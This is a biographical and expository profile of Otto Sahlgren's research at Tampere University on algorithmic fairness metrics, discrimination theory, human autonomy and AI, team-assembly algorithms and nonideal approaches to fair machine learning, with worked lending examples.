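# Otto Sahlgren: philosopher of AI ethics at Tampere University

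## Training in philosophy and education, and the first work on discrimination, 2019–2021

Otto Sahlgren is a philosopher at Tampere University in Finland who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Most of Sahlgren's writing is about algorithmic fairness, the study of what makes predictions about people, and decisions based on those predictions, fair or unfair. The rest is about human autonomy and the use of pupils' data in schools.

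Sahlgren wrote two master's theses at Tampere, in philosophy (2020) and in educational studies (2021). Both take some technical background for granted.

### Predictive models and where bias gets in

A predictive model is a program that uses patterns in past data to estimate an unknown fact about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. To build one, a bank decides what to predict and gathers records of earlier customers, including how each loan turned out. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program's settings until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The model gives each new applicant a score, and the bank lends to people who score above some threshold.

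In *What is Algorithmic Bias?*, an undated blog post, Sahlgren observes that the popular view of such models as a quick cure for human prejudice has lost much of its credibility. Sahlgren's philosophy thesis, *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect* (2020), describes how bias can enter at every stage of building and using a model. Even the choice of what to predict can introduce it. Officials in Allegheny County, in the United States, wanted to predict serious child abuse, but such cases are too rare to train a model on. Their tool instead predicts whether someone will report a family again and whether the agency will take the child away, so neighbours who make nuisance calls can raise a family's score. Police records have a similar defect because they count arrests rather than crimes.

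Deleting a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity, that should not count against people) often changes little, since a postcode or a list of online "likes" can carry the same information. The people who use a model also add their own bias. In an experiment that Sahlgren cites, participants who saw a computed risk score still raised it for black defendants and lowered it for white ones.

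Much of Sahlgren's argument depends on distinguishing two meanings of "bias". A model has a statistical bias if its estimates differ from the true figures for the population, and a moral bias if its outputs differ from some norm of how people ought to fare. A model can be free of statistical bias and still pass on an injustice because it accurately describes an unjust society.

### Fairness metrics

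A fairness metric is a statistic that compares how a predictive model treats different groups. Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable prediction ("will repay"), Y = 1 for the matching fact (the person does repay), and A = 0 or A = 1 for the two groups. Statistical parity holds when both groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ=1|A=0) = P(Ŷ=1|A=1)

This does not depend on whether the predictions are right. A lender could satisfy it by approving men at random and women according to their savings.

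Separation, or equalized odds, is the condition that error rates are equal across groups:

P(Ŷ=1|Y=y, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1|Y=y, A=1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among people who would in fact repay, members of each group have the same chance of approval, and the same goes for people who would default. Sufficiency starts from the prediction and asks how often it comes true:

P(Y=1|Ŷ=ŷ, A=0) = P(Y=1|Ŷ=ŷ, A=1), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

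The part that concerns favourable predictions is called predictive parity: P(Y=1|Ŷ=1,A=0) = P(Y=1|Ŷ=1,A=1). For models that give scores, the corresponding requirement is calibration, which means that a given score should correspond to the same probability whichever group a person belongs to.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay in group 0 and 30 in group 1. These shares are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the model approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, so separation holds. It approves 56 people in group 0 (48 + 8) and 38 in group 1 (24 + 14), so statistical parity fails. Sufficiency also fails, because 86 per cent of the people approved in group 0 would repay (48 of 56), but only 63 per cent of those approved in group 1 (24 of 38). Separation and sufficiency generally conflict when base rates differ.

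### When discrimination is wrong, and what disrespect adds

None of these formulas explains why an unfair prediction is wrong. Sahlgren's early work sought an explanation in the idea of respect. *Data-Driven Discrimination and (Dis)Respect* (Sahlgren, 2019), a three-page paper for a technology ethics seminar in Turku in October 2019, addressed this theme, and the philosophy thesis followed in March 2020. The thesis examines whether Benjamin Eidelson's theory, which traces the wrong of discrimination to disrespect, can both identify the wrongful cases of algorithmic discrimination and explain why they are wrong. Eidelson presented the theory in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). The thesis uses conceptual analysis and draws on the philosophical literature and published studies of decision systems.

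Sahlgren starts from a morally neutral definition of discrimination. To discriminate against someone is to treat them less favourably than one treats, or would treat, another person, where a perceived difference between the two helps to explain the treatment. An insurer who charges young men more for car insurance based on accident figures does this. Sahlgren defines such cases as statistical discrimination, in which the insurer has evidence that a trait predicts something of interest, perceives two customers as differing in that trait, and treats one of them worse because of the evidence and the perceived difference together. Any system that sorts people by predicted outcomes will fit this definition, so calling an algorithm discriminatory in this sense does not imply that it is wrong to use it.

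Sahlgren sides with Eidelson, who argues that discrimination is wrong when it is disrespectful, meaning that the decision-maker does not give someone's standing as a person the weight it should have in deliberation. On another view, the wrong lies in hostile or contemptuous attitudes, but an employer who avoids hiring women because they more often take parental leave may be thinking only of costs. Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination wrongs people by expressing that they are inferior, which seems to miss rules such as height requirements that can exclude people without conveying any insult.

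That standing has two parts, equal worth and autonomy. Respect for equal worth means valuing a person's interests as much as anyone else's unless there is good reason to discount them. Respect for autonomy brings in two conditions:

- **Character Condition:** the decision-maker gives reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has shaped their own life, where such evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
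- **Agency Condition:** judgments about the person's choices do not belittle their capacity to make those choices.

An employer who rejects a former felon solely because of their criminal record, ignoring clear signs that they have changed their life, breaches the Character Condition, even if former felons as a group are in fact more likely to offend. Sahlgren then adds an Equal Autonomy Condition, adapted from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, which requires the decision-maker to meet both requirements equally for everyone compared. Without it, a decision-maker who gave every applicant adequate respect, but some more than adequate respect, would not count as discriminating.

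One of Sahlgren's examples describes a wrong that a theory based only on harm would miss. A data miner skews a dataset against an ethnic group out of racial prejudice, and a colleague notices and repairs it before anyone uses the model. Nobody ends up worse off, and an audit of the finished model's outputs would find nothing, but the data miner has already wronged the group by failing to treat its members as equals.

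Sahlgren calls cases like this "tainted" because the disrespect comes from people who design or use the system. "Unalloyed" cases are far harder. In these, well-meaning people use an accurate model for a sensible purpose, but it still puts a group at a disadvantage because the data reflect real inequality. Sahlgren rejects several arguments that these cases are wrong in themselves. Inaccuracy cannot be the basic problem, since an accurate stereotype can also be objectionable. Relying on statistics cannot be the problem either, since courts convict people on DNA evidence, which is statistical.

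Sahlgren is more sympathetic to the complaint that algorithms fail to treat people as individuals. A system with a fixed list of inputs cannot take into account that a driver was speeding towards a hospital, and Sahlgren grants that algorithms lack the "deliberative flexibility" of a human judge. Sahlgren replies that the missing information may not be reasonably available, and that a system which reduces everybody to a score treats nobody worse than anybody else in this respect. This is perhaps the weakest part of the argument, because Sahlgren concedes that Eidelson never says what "reasonably available" means, and equal disregard for everyone's individuality could still be a serious wrong, even if "discrimination" is the wrong word for it.

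If unalloyed discrimination is wrong, it must be wrong because of its consequences. Sahlgren adopts Eidelson's Broad Harms Argument, which weighs the benefits of a practice against a wide range of harms. These include material harms (such as missing a flight after a search), the humiliation of people who believe that officials singled them out, and their loss of standing in the eyes of onlookers. Slow effects on society also count, such as when police profiling teaches people to link ethnicity with crime and so leads them to treat each other with disrespect. The harm also depends on a group's history. Young men who pay more for car insurance, for example, have no history of oppression that the higher price could evoke.

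### The account applied to sentencing

COMPAS is a program that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had wrongly marked 44.9 per cent of black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white ones as likely to do so. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly marked 28.0 per cent of black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white ones as unlikely to. These unequal error rates violate separation. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant roughly the same probability of reoffending for both groups, which is what sufficiency requires.

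In the thesis, Sahlgren argues that COMPAS discriminates in the neutral sense, as any risk score does, and then asks whether it shows disrespect. Race was not among the 137 inputs, and the same thresholds applied to everyone, so Sahlgren concludes that COMPAS treated defendants equally and that ProPublica was really making "a disguised demand for redistributive justice". Equal error rates would require different thresholds for different races, which would reduce public safety somewhat. Sahlgren allows that the demand might be just, but argues that it aims to correct past wrongs and does not show unequal treatment. The last step is to weigh broad harms. On this account, using the scores is wrong if they deepen distrust of the courts and strengthen the association of black people with crime by more than any gain in safety can justify, even if the statistics are sound and the judges mean well.

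This verdict is open to two challenges. First, it equates equal treatment with a common threshold, which someone who thinks innocent people should run equal risks of a false alarm will not accept. Second, COMPAS is a poor example of an unalloyed system. It was about 65 per cent accurate, barely better than the 63 per cent that lay people reached with seven facts about each defendant, and by Sahlgren's own analysis arrest data are a distorted record of crime. Sahlgren sees the accuracy problem and asks the reader to imagine a better system of the same kind, which preserves the philosophical point but makes the verdict on the actual COMPAS less certain.

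Sahlgren raises and accepts another awkward result of the theory. Many of the broad harms depend on what people believe, so a profiling system that nobody knows about would avoid them. Secret algorithmic discrimination may therefore be morally neutral in a narrow range of cases where the benefits also exceed the material harms. Sahlgren calls this conclusion striking but defends it, arguing that secrecy undermines trust, accountability and integrity, which are reasons against it even where the charge of discrimination fails.

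### Fairness as something schools have to prove

Accountability became the main subject of Sahlgren's next thesis, *Constructing algorithmic impacts on equality* (2021), submitted for the degree in educational studies. The thesis examines data-driven education, which uses data about pupils and students, often with predictive models, to guide teaching and school decisions. It contains the manuscript of an article that *Learning, Media and Technology* published the same year, so the two present a single study. The Academy of Finland supported the article, and Sahlgren was by then a doctoral candidate.

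Sahlgren writes about a school system under pressure to show results. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise A-level grades. It lowered almost 40 per cent of them and affected ethnic minority and poorer students most. After such episodes schools want evidence that their software is fair, and fairness metrics seem to provide it. Sahlgren asks how using the metrics in this way changes the meaning of fairness and what schools are accountable for. As in the philosophy thesis, Sahlgren does no fieldwork. The study draws on research on algorithmic fairness and education policy, and takes its method from political sociology, where scholars study tests, league tables and indicators as instruments of government that shape what they measure.

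On this reading, a fairness check involves several political decisions. Someone has to choose which groups to compare, how to draw their boundaries, which metric to use, and which differences between pupils may legitimately affect the result. The last choice matters a great deal because counting past attainment as "merit" holds pupils responsible for it, including whatever part they owe to a quiet room and parents with time to help. Sahlgren's central finding is that such choices are not politically or ethically neutral, and that some of them can reproduce existing inequality and make it look legitimate.

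Under the formulas above, a perfect model, where Ŷ = Y for every pupil, satisfies both separation and sufficiency because it makes no errors, however wide the gap in attainment between rich and poor. For the same model, statistical parity reduces to P(Y=1|A=0) = P(Y=1|A=1), which is false as long as the gap exists. Sahlgren adopts the terms of the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who call metrics like separation and sufficiency "bias-preserving" and metrics like statistical parity "bias-transforming". A school that certifies its software with a bias-preserving metric is in effect deciding that it is not responsible for the gap.

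Ability grouping, in which a model sorts pupils into advanced and lower sets, shows what the statistics leave out. A wrong placement can put one pupil in a class they will probably fail and keep another out of a class that would suit them, and an error rate does not measure which mistake is worse. If the lower set gets weaker teaching, even a correct placement may be unfair. Debiasing, which means changing a model's data, training or outputs to improve its score on a fairness metric, does not solve these problems. One technique changes "fail" to "pass" for disadvantaged pupils close to the threshold. Sahlgren compares it to the well-documented habit in schools under pressure of concentrating on pupils just below the pass mark without changing the teaching. Companies that sell the software can also choose whichever metric makes their product look best.

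Sahlgren calls for empirical research on how far schools actually behave like this. He also grants that fairness checks can help to manage risks, especially when schools use several metrics together. The strongest reading of his argument is open to doubt, because a school might use an accurate, bias-preserving model to find the pupils most likely to drop out and then spend extra money on them. In that case, accuracy would promote equality. Sahlgren had made much the same point in his philosophy thesis about directing preventive mental health care to the people most at risk.

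Sahlgren's emphasis shifted between the two theses. In 2020 Sahlgren separated wrongful discrimination from the demand to redistribute, and treated the complaint against COMPAS as a matter of redistribution. A year later, Sahlgren was criticising schools and software vendors for using metrics to draw that line. The positions are compatible, since a practice can be free of discrimination and still leave an injustice in place. But the article deliberately sets aside what fairness itself demands when inequality is built into the data, a question the doctoral research would take up.

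## Human autonomy, teams and city services: joint research with Arto Laitinen and others, 2020–2023

In the philosophy thesis, Sahlgren treated autonomy as one of the two parts of a person's standing. Sahlgren then examined autonomy itself with Arto Laitinen, Professor of Social Philosophy at Tampere University, who had already written about personhood, recognition and dignity in robotic care. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) ask what autonomy consists of, how AI systems can help or hinder it, and whether a machine can respect anybody.

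### What autonomy consists of

Engineers use the word "autonomous" in a weak sense, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous because it runs without outside control. Human autonomy is more demanding because it means self-rule, which includes weighing reasons, forming one's own values, acting on them and resisting impulses. Laitinen and Sahlgren divide it into five dimensions, add the outside resources that people need, and hold that full autonomy requires all of them.

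They begin with capacities. People are born with the potential to govern themselves, and most develop it to a sufficient level by adulthood. The authors base the right to respect on this potential. If the right depended instead on actually governing one's own life, women whose society had brought them up never to decide anything for themselves would have no claim to respect, and nobody could object on grounds of autonomy. AI can weaken people's capacities if they delegate tasks they need to keep practising, or it can help by freeing their time for decisions that matter more to them.

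A person's capacities give rise to requirements, which are other people's duties to respect and support that person's autonomy. These duties are weighty, but weightier considerations can override them. For example, a system may steer someone for their own good only if they face a substantial and preventable harm, the steering is very likely to prevent it, the benefits outweigh the risks, and nothing less intrusive would work. Medical advice is more likely to meet these conditions than an online shop's suggestions. Software cannot create or remove such duties, so the requirements serve mainly as a standard for judging it.

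The relational dimension of autonomy is respect from others. On this view, recognition by other people is part of being autonomous and also helps people become autonomous. Software that "predicts" a person's gender, or a form with no category for non-binary people, overrides something that people are entitled to define for themselves. A platform that lets them describe themselves respects that entitlement.

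Self-respect often depends on this recognition, because people can absorb others' low opinion of them. Fake pornographic videos of real people and search engines that repeat racial stereotypes can damage self-respect. A tool that helps someone manage alone may strengthen it.

The authors count the actual exercise of autonomy as a separate dimension, because even a capable, respected and self-respecting person can live by whim or defer blindly to others. A recommender system (a program that suggests products, songs or videos based on past behaviour) can support the exercise of autonomy by offering meaningful alternatives, or undermine it by feeding an addiction.

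Finally, people need material, economic, legal, cultural and informational resources. Like oxygen, these are preconditions of autonomy, not parts of it. Nobody can choose between becoming an opera singer and a footballer where neither opera nor football exists. AI affects these resources when it helps decide who gets a loan or a benefit, when platforms widen or narrow the range of culture available, and when people cannot find out how a system reached a decision about them.

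### How a machine can fail to respect someone

In *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, a blog post based on the article, Sahlgren and Laitinen imagine a walker whose path is blocked by a pushy salesperson, a fallen tree or a broken delivery robot. The walker is equally stuck in all three cases, but only the salesperson has done anything wrong, because only a moral agent can have duties. The robot still differs from the tree because people made it for a purpose and it can fall short of how it should be.

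The article explains this difference by distinguishing ought-to-do norms, which concern how an agent should act, from ought-to-be norms, which concern what a thing should be like. A heart ought to pump blood and a clock ought to show the right time, though neither has a duty to do so. Similarly, an AI system ought to be such that it does not hinder human autonomy. It can meet or breach this standard even though it cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone.

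Laitinen and Sahlgren work out what the standard requires by asking what a moral agent in the machine's place would owe the people affected. The answer determines how the machine ought to be (the ought-to-be norm), and the people responsible for the machine then have duties to make it that way. They discuss eight ways of violating autonomy, from physical obstruction, coercion and manipulation to ignoring how people define themselves, and pair each human duty with a norm for machines. The duties and norms do not match exactly, for instance because a person need not sacrifice themselves for others, while a machine presumably has no right to self-preservation.

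One of the article's examples is a gaming addict whose recommender keeps suggesting new games. The addict wants to play but also wants to stop wanting to, and the system tracks only clicks, which show the first desire. A shop assistant who knew about the struggle and kept bringing out new games would be exploiting a weakness. So the recommender ought to be such that it does not feed the addiction and lets the user turn such suggestions off. Its designers ought to build that option and avoid optimising only for time spent. The company ought to be open about what the system optimises, and legislators ought to act if companies will not. The user keeps some responsibility too, since treating adults as helpless in the face of AI would itself be disrespectful. This is only one way to divide the responsibilities, because the authors list engineers, salespeople, users, maintenance staff and legislators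 as responsible but do not say how much falls to each.

Even if only people have duties, ought-to-be norms seem useful, most of all where a machine does something that nobody planned. In a thought experiment by El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), a self-driving car learns to follow the car ahead so closely that its nervous passenger stops braking, for fear of a collision. No human set out to coerce the passenger, but it is clear that a car ought not to be like this, even before anyone works out whether the engineers could have foreseen it. The norm does not settle who is to blame, which is often the harder question.

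In *Towards a Conception of Sociotechnical Pathology*, Sahlgren (2021) compares four ways of understanding disorders of social life that technology helps to cause, such as feedback loops in which biased decisions become the data for the next round of decisions. Sahlgren leans towards the view that such a disorder is a society's failure to keep growing and transforming itself, or a breakdown of its way of life.

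### Whether transparency is enough

Laitinen and Sahlgren are fairly optimistic about recommender systems. They argue that most of the conflict between AI and autonomy comes from features designers could change, such as opacity and poor privacy. In their view, a recommendation openly presented as one gives people options without bypassing their thinking. They find constant, personalised nudging worrying because of its degree and scope, not because it is a different kind of influence.

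Philosophers of autonomy often distinguish authenticity, whether a person's values and desires are really their own, from agency, whether the person can act on them and has worthwhile options. Laitinen and Sahlgren's model covers both. It includes resources, which belong mostly to agency, and requires that an autonomous will be free of manipulation. But the distinction reveals a weakness in the case for open recommendations. The philosopher Jon Elster described how people adapt their preferences to what is available, like the fox who decides he does not want the grapes he cannot reach. Someone who sees the same narrow selection for years may come to like it, even if every item is labelled "recommended for you". Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found that an algorithm's recommendations significantly influenced how people rated videos. Laitinen and Sahlgren could reply that this is a problem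 of scope, which they already count as a concern, but labelling the recommendations does not solve it.

In *Autonomy by design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) raise a related problem about expertise. They divide autonomy within a domain of skill into the competence to make informed judgments there and the capacity to form genuine values about it. Using cases from medicine, finance and education, they argue that AI decision support can erode both, because users lack reliable signs that the system is failing and their values may shift without their noticing. This could happen even to a doctor who freely chose to use such a system, which casts doubt on the 2021 article's claim that delegating a task does not in itself compromise autonomy if the choice is deliberate and free of manipulation. The article recognises that capacities may decline over time, but leaves this to be assessed case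 by case. The remedies Buijsman and colleagues propose include carefully specifying the system's role, alerting users to reasons for doubting its output, and helping professionals reflect on their practice.

Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) build on the model in *Safeguarding Autonomy*. They take from it the idea that becoming autonomous involves building competence and having duties to one another. They add this as a first stage to their own account of decision-making, in which a person gets informed, forms a set of options and chooses. For each phase of developing a machine-learning system, they then pair each possible effect on users' autonomy with a question, which makes the philosophy easier for developers and auditors to apply.

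They also describe "forced over-reliance", in which people have to use a system to avoid social exclusion. This limits another reassurance in the 2021 article, that people often control whether they adopt a technology. People can choose whether to use a music app, but they have much less choice when they can claim a benefit only through one website.

### The city project and the report on AI ethics

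Sahlgren also worked on these questions in KITE (Human-Centered AI Solutions for the Smart City), a Tampere University project that ran from November 2019 to December 2022. According to its *Deliverables* page, the project aimed to develop AI applications, and methods for designing them, with companies, the city and end-users, so that the results would be understandable, acceptable and ethically sustainable. The target areas included smart traffic and the city's own decision-making.

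Business Tampere's *Human-centered artificial intelligence solutions are being promoted in Tampere, Finland* reports a project budget of about €920,000 from the EU, the university and Business Tampere. Five research groups took part, including one on the ethics of AI. The project was originally due to finish in April 2022.

Sahlgren's main contribution was the report *Ethics in the AI Lifecycle* (2023), which Laitinen supervised. It condenses the many published guidelines into four principles: avoid unnecessary and disproportionate harm; promote the good of humans, animals and the environment; protect freedom, autonomy and dignity; and comply with the law and promote justice. Tampere University's *Public values and human rights should guide the development and use* (2023) explains that the principles apply throughout a system's life cycle, from first brainstorming to shutdown. Some problems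 appear only when people start using a system, so an assessment before launch is not enough.

The report also addresses several levels of action, because designers and developers often find abstract principles hard to apply. Individuals and teams need suitable skills and tools, organisations need standards and a range of expertise, and legislators need to set binding rules. Sahlgren recommends that people should be able to see the evidence behind decisions about them and challenge the outcome. Organisations should have to assess the effects on human rights, data protection, non-discrimination and the environment before introducing a system and regularly while using it. Some uses should be illegal, including "social scoring", or rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that affect how others treat them. These proposals make it clearer who is responsible for the duties in the autonomy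 article, though a small company may struggle to carry out so many assessments.

### Sorting people into teams

Schools and employers can use algorithms to decide who works with whom. Sahlgren and Laitinen (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness and its Limits in Group-Formation*, observe that many fairness metrics also apply when a program selects a single team, because a place on the team is then a benefit like any other. The metrics have the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. For example, a team can have equal numbers of men and women but no women of colour, and a rule that every team should be equally suited to its project is satisfied even if all the teams are equally unsuited.

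The more original part of the paper concerns groups for which fairness is not the deciding consideration. Most people get their citizenship and family by birth. In Plato's *Republic*, the state raises children collectively and assigns them the tasks that suit them best. However good the match, this violates the children's right to choose a career and their parents' right to raise them. A manager may reasonably prefer volunteers to the best-qualified staff. A soldier who knows a better route should still follow the captain's order, because who has the authority to decide is a separate question from which decision is best.

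In such cases fairness may lack action-guidance, meaning that it may not help an agent decide what to do in an actual choice. People can still judge whether the resulting group is fair, even if nobody chose its members. When someone does have to choose a team, the authors want them to balance fairness with usefulness, solidarity and diversity, within the limits of people's rights. They do not say how to weigh these four values against one another.

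In 2023, both philosophers worked with computer scientists on a method for assembling teams that balances several goals at once. Rodrigo Borges, Sahlgren, Sami Koivunen, Kostas Stefanidis, Thomas Olsson and Laitinen published the work as a preprint, *Computational Team Assembly with Fairness Constraints*, and as a short conference paper, *Multi-Objective Fairness in Team Assembly*. Both papers present the same method and experiment.

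The program tries to minimise total cost and four kinds of unfairness. Two of these measure how unevenly the cost is spread across team members and across the project's requirements. The other two compare groups. If a team T has n₀ members from one group and n₁ from the other, and costs C₀ and C₁ for them, then:

Representation gap = |n₀ − n₁| / |T|

Cost gap = |C₀ − C₁| / (C₀ + C₁)

A team of two men and one woman has a representation gap of one third. If the men receive 80 per cent of the money, the cost gap is 0.6.

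Checking every possible team would take too long, so the program works in two stages. It first removes any candidate whom another beats across the project's requirements. It then forms random teams from the remaining candidates, discards teams that lack a required skill, and compares the rest on all five goals. In the experiment, the first stage removed 77 per cent of candidates on average, and the final comparison removed 98 per cent of teams.

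The data came from a freelancing website and covered 1,211 candidates, 175 skills and 600 projects. The dataset's creators had assigned each candidate to one of two hypothetical groups in place of a real protected attribute. Borges and colleagues used one version with an even split and another with a 10/90 split. They compared their program with an "incremental" method, which adds one suitable person at a time, and a "fair allocation" method, which does the same while trying to balance the groups. The table shows average results, with the new program set to consider all the goals together.

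| Candidate pool | Method | Total cost | Representation gap | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Incremental | 23.3 | 0.480 | 0.610 |
| 50/50 | Fair allocation | 29.2 | 0.238 | 0.447 |
| 50/50 | New program | 39.1 | 0.144 | 0.107 |
| 10/90 | Incremental | 23.4 | 0.758 | 0.875 |
| 10/90 | Fair allocation | 31.2 | 0.413 | 0.600 |
| 10/90 | New program | 37.7 | 0.432 | 0.460 |

With an even pool, the new program nearly closed the cost gap, but its teams cost 68 per cent more than the incremental method's. With an uneven pool it achieved much less, and fair allocation produced slightly better representation. This suggests that an employer with few applicants from one group cannot rely on a better selection program to fix the problem.

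The measures are also rough. Workload is measured by pay, so a freelancer who charges more counts as having more work than one who charges less for the same tasks. Nobody tested whether the teams worked well together, and none of the goals reflects whether people wanted to join, which mattered a great deal in the 2020 paper.

The program chooses the final team by adding up its scores, which assumes that different kinds of fairness can be measured on a common scale. Whether values always share such a scale is an old philosophical problem. The title of Sahlgren's conference paper on robots, *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), refers to this problem.

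### What recruiters reported

For *Pitfalls and Tensions in Digitalizing Talent Acquisition* (2023), Koivunen, Sahlgren, Saara Ala-Luopa and Olsson analysed 47 interviews with human-resources professionals in Finland, including recruiters and people who put teams together, to learn how they see digital tools. They identified 14 tensions and pitfalls, and found that autonomy, fairness and usefulness were often the values most at risk.

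Detailed data about applicants may help recruiters choose more accurately, but it can also invade privacy and lead to discrimination. Recruiters may treat applicants unequally if applications arrive through several channels in different formats. Recorded video interviews give people time to prepare careful answers, but poor picture or sound quality can affect how a recruiter or a program assesses them.

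Tampere University's *The research of recruitment concerns almost everyone at some point* (2023) reports three broader findings. The interviewees tended to draw a sharp line between human and automated decisions. The tools offered standard solutions, although recruitment situations vary widely. The vendors also had incentives to offer products that might not meet their customers' practical needs. The researchers interviewed people who hire, not job seekers, and interviews cannot show how often any of this harms applicants.

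## Doctoral research on fairness in an unjust society, 2022 to the present

Sahlgren's doctoral project takes up the question that the article on schools had set aside. According to Tampere University's staff page, it aims to give a normative account of algorithmic fairness for nonideal conditions and structural inequality, meaning inequality that institutions and markets sustain even when nobody intends it. In December 2025 the page still listed Sahlgren as a doctoral researcher in philosophy. An English version from November 2024, *Otto Sahlgren*, places the post in the Faculty of Social Sciences. By early December 2026 no public record of a dissertation defence or a new post had appeared. The main publications on the staff page all date from 2021, so the project description may be some years old.

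The research began with *What's (Not) Ideal about Fair Machine Learning?*, a one-page abstract for a 2022 conference in Oxford. Its title refers to a long dispute in political philosophy.

### Ideal theory and the charge against fairness metrics

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls divided the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory concerns the principles that would govern a well-ordered society in which circumstances are favourable and everyone complies. Nonideal theory concerns what to do when people break the rules or past injustice still has effects, including questions of punishment and just war. Rawls put ideal theory first because it describes the society to aim for. Critics doubt that it helps much. Charles Mills objected that ideal theorists leave out actual oppression, such as racism, and so misunderstand how injustice works. Amartya Sen argued that people can rank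 two societies without knowing what a perfect one would look like.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, brought this dispute to machine learning. They argue that most research on fair prediction is small-scale ideal theory. A researcher imagines a fair state of affairs, such as one in which gender makes no difference to who gets a loan. The researcher then chooses a metric for how far a model is from that state, and adjusts the model to reduce the distance while losing as little accuracy as possible. Even the choice of metric involves a value judgment. "Gender makes no difference" could mean that approval is statistically independent of gender or that gender has no causal effect on approval, and a model may meet one condition without meeting the other.

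Fazelpour and Lipton find the same faults here as in ideal theory generally. First, the metrics miss some injustices. A judge who refuses parole to every defendant, whatever the facts, treats all groups alike and would satisfy the metrics, although many of those defendants have a serious complaint. Second, a metric measures the size of a gap but not its cause, so closing the gap may be the wrong remedy. They compare this with the argument that governments should end affirmative action now because a just society would be blind to race. Third, the metrics do not specify who should correct an injustice when others neglect their duties.

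Their alternative, which comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, is to start with an actual complaint, look for its causes and ask who can change them. Ideals are still useful as hypotheses about what would solve the problem, and people should revise those that fail.

### Six approaches and one lender

Fazelpour and Lipton left open what a nonideal approach would look like in practice. Sahlgren answers this in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024), presented at a European workshop on algorithmic fairness in Mainz on 3 July. It describes six approaches, three that change what the ideal is for and three that change which facts the evaluator considers.

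The differences are easier to see if the lender in the earlier example can choose among three models, including the original, model B. As before, 60 of the 100 applicants in group 0 and 30 of the 100 in group 1 would repay.

| Model | Group 0: approved (would repay) | Group 1: approved (would repay) | Condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (54) | 20 (18) | Sufficiency |
| B | 56 (48) | 38 (24) | Separation |
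| C | 45 (42) | 45 (27) | Statistical parity |

Each model satisfies one condition and violates the other two, so a lender who requires all three conditions cannot choose any of the models. Models A and B both lead to 72 repaid loans, but B moves six of them from group 0 to group 1 and produces 22 defaults instead of 8.

**Negativism** looks for particular wrongs and their causes without relying on a positive ideal. Under model A, the lender would notice that it rejects 12 of the 30 creditworthy applicants in group 1 but only 6 of the 60 in group 0. Perhaps the model relies on credit histories, and many people in group 1 have paid rent for years but lack a credit history because banks used to refuse them. Adding rent records might then fix part of the problem before anyone agrees on a definition of fairness. Sahlgren thinks this approach fits public campaigns well, since they usually target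 a specific injustice. The approach still needs some account of why a disparity is wrong, and the lender might reasonably disagree with its applicants about that.

**Comparativism**, which follows Sen, ranks the options that are actually available. Sahlgren's example is Lee and Floridi's (2021) work on mortgage lending, which treats fairness as a trade-off between objectives and compares a model with the existing way of making decisions. Suppose the lender's staff currently approve 50 people in group 0, of whom 43 repay, and 15 in group 1, of whom 12 repay. Model A would lend to more of the creditworthy people in each group and cause fewer defaults in both, but the gap in approval rates would grow from 35 to 40 percentage points. Sahlgren acknowledges that a ranking requires some standard, and here the result depends on whether the lender cares more about access to credit or about the gap.

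Under **transitional fairness**, the ideal remains a long-term target, and steps towards it are assessed for whether they are feasible, effective and morally permissible. Debiasing then becomes a series of changes over years, some unrelated to software. Suppose the lender's target is equal approval rates. Switching to model C at once would mean that 18 of the 45 borrowers in group 1 default, damaging their credit records and making their next loan harder to get. Such harm is possible in theory. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) cites work on credit ratings by Liu and colleagues, who showed that some fairness interventions can harm the groups they should protect. The lender might therefore start with model A, offer smaller first loans to people it would otherwise refuse, and raise approvals as more of them can repay. Creditworthy people whom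 it refuses in the meantime would bear much of the burden. For Sahlgren, the central question of transitional fairness is how to share short-term and long-term burdens between groups, which the paper does not answer.

The remaining approaches are "fact-sensitive". Sahlgren objects to a simplification only when it hides something that matters for the decision. Simplifications can be useful, as physicists learn a great deal from idealized frictionless surfaces.

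**Attending to past injustice** means asking why the groups differ. If fewer people in group 1 can repay because employers and landlords shut their parents out, model A's predictions are accurate but perpetuate the disadvantage. On this approach, the lender should aim to repair the damage, which favours model B or C, or perhaps a change in loan terms. How much of that repair is the lender's responsibility and how much is the state's remains an open question.

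**Attending to what happens after the prediction** means that the lender evaluates how its staff use the model, as well as the model itself. Model B's predictions have equal error rates in both groups, but suppose loan officers reject one in four of the creditworthy people it approves in group 1 and none of those it approves in group 0. Only 18 of the 30 creditworthy applicants in group 1 then get a loan, or 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in group 0.

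**Partial compliance** theory drops the assumption that everyone else does their share. Dai and colleagues tested the consequences in a simulated job market with 50 employers. In each round, 1,250 new applicants arrive and every employer hires ten people. Applicants' scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 in the advantaged group and −0.3 in the disadvantaged group. Some employers hire the highest scorers. The others apply a form of statistical parity, either "global", where hires match the group make-up of all applicants in the market, or "local", where they match that of the employer's own applicants. If an employer draws 15 per cent of its applicants from a group that makes up 25 per cent of the market, local parity requires only 15 per cent of its hires to come from that group.

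When only some employers adopted parity, the market moved much less than proportionally towards the result of universal adoption. The shortfall was larger with global parity, but local parity could lead to extreme segregation between employers once applicants could choose strategically where to apply. Dai and colleagues stress that their model is deliberately simple and does not depict a real labour market. Still, it shows why a lender cannot assume that its own fair model will produce a proportionate improvement in the credit market.

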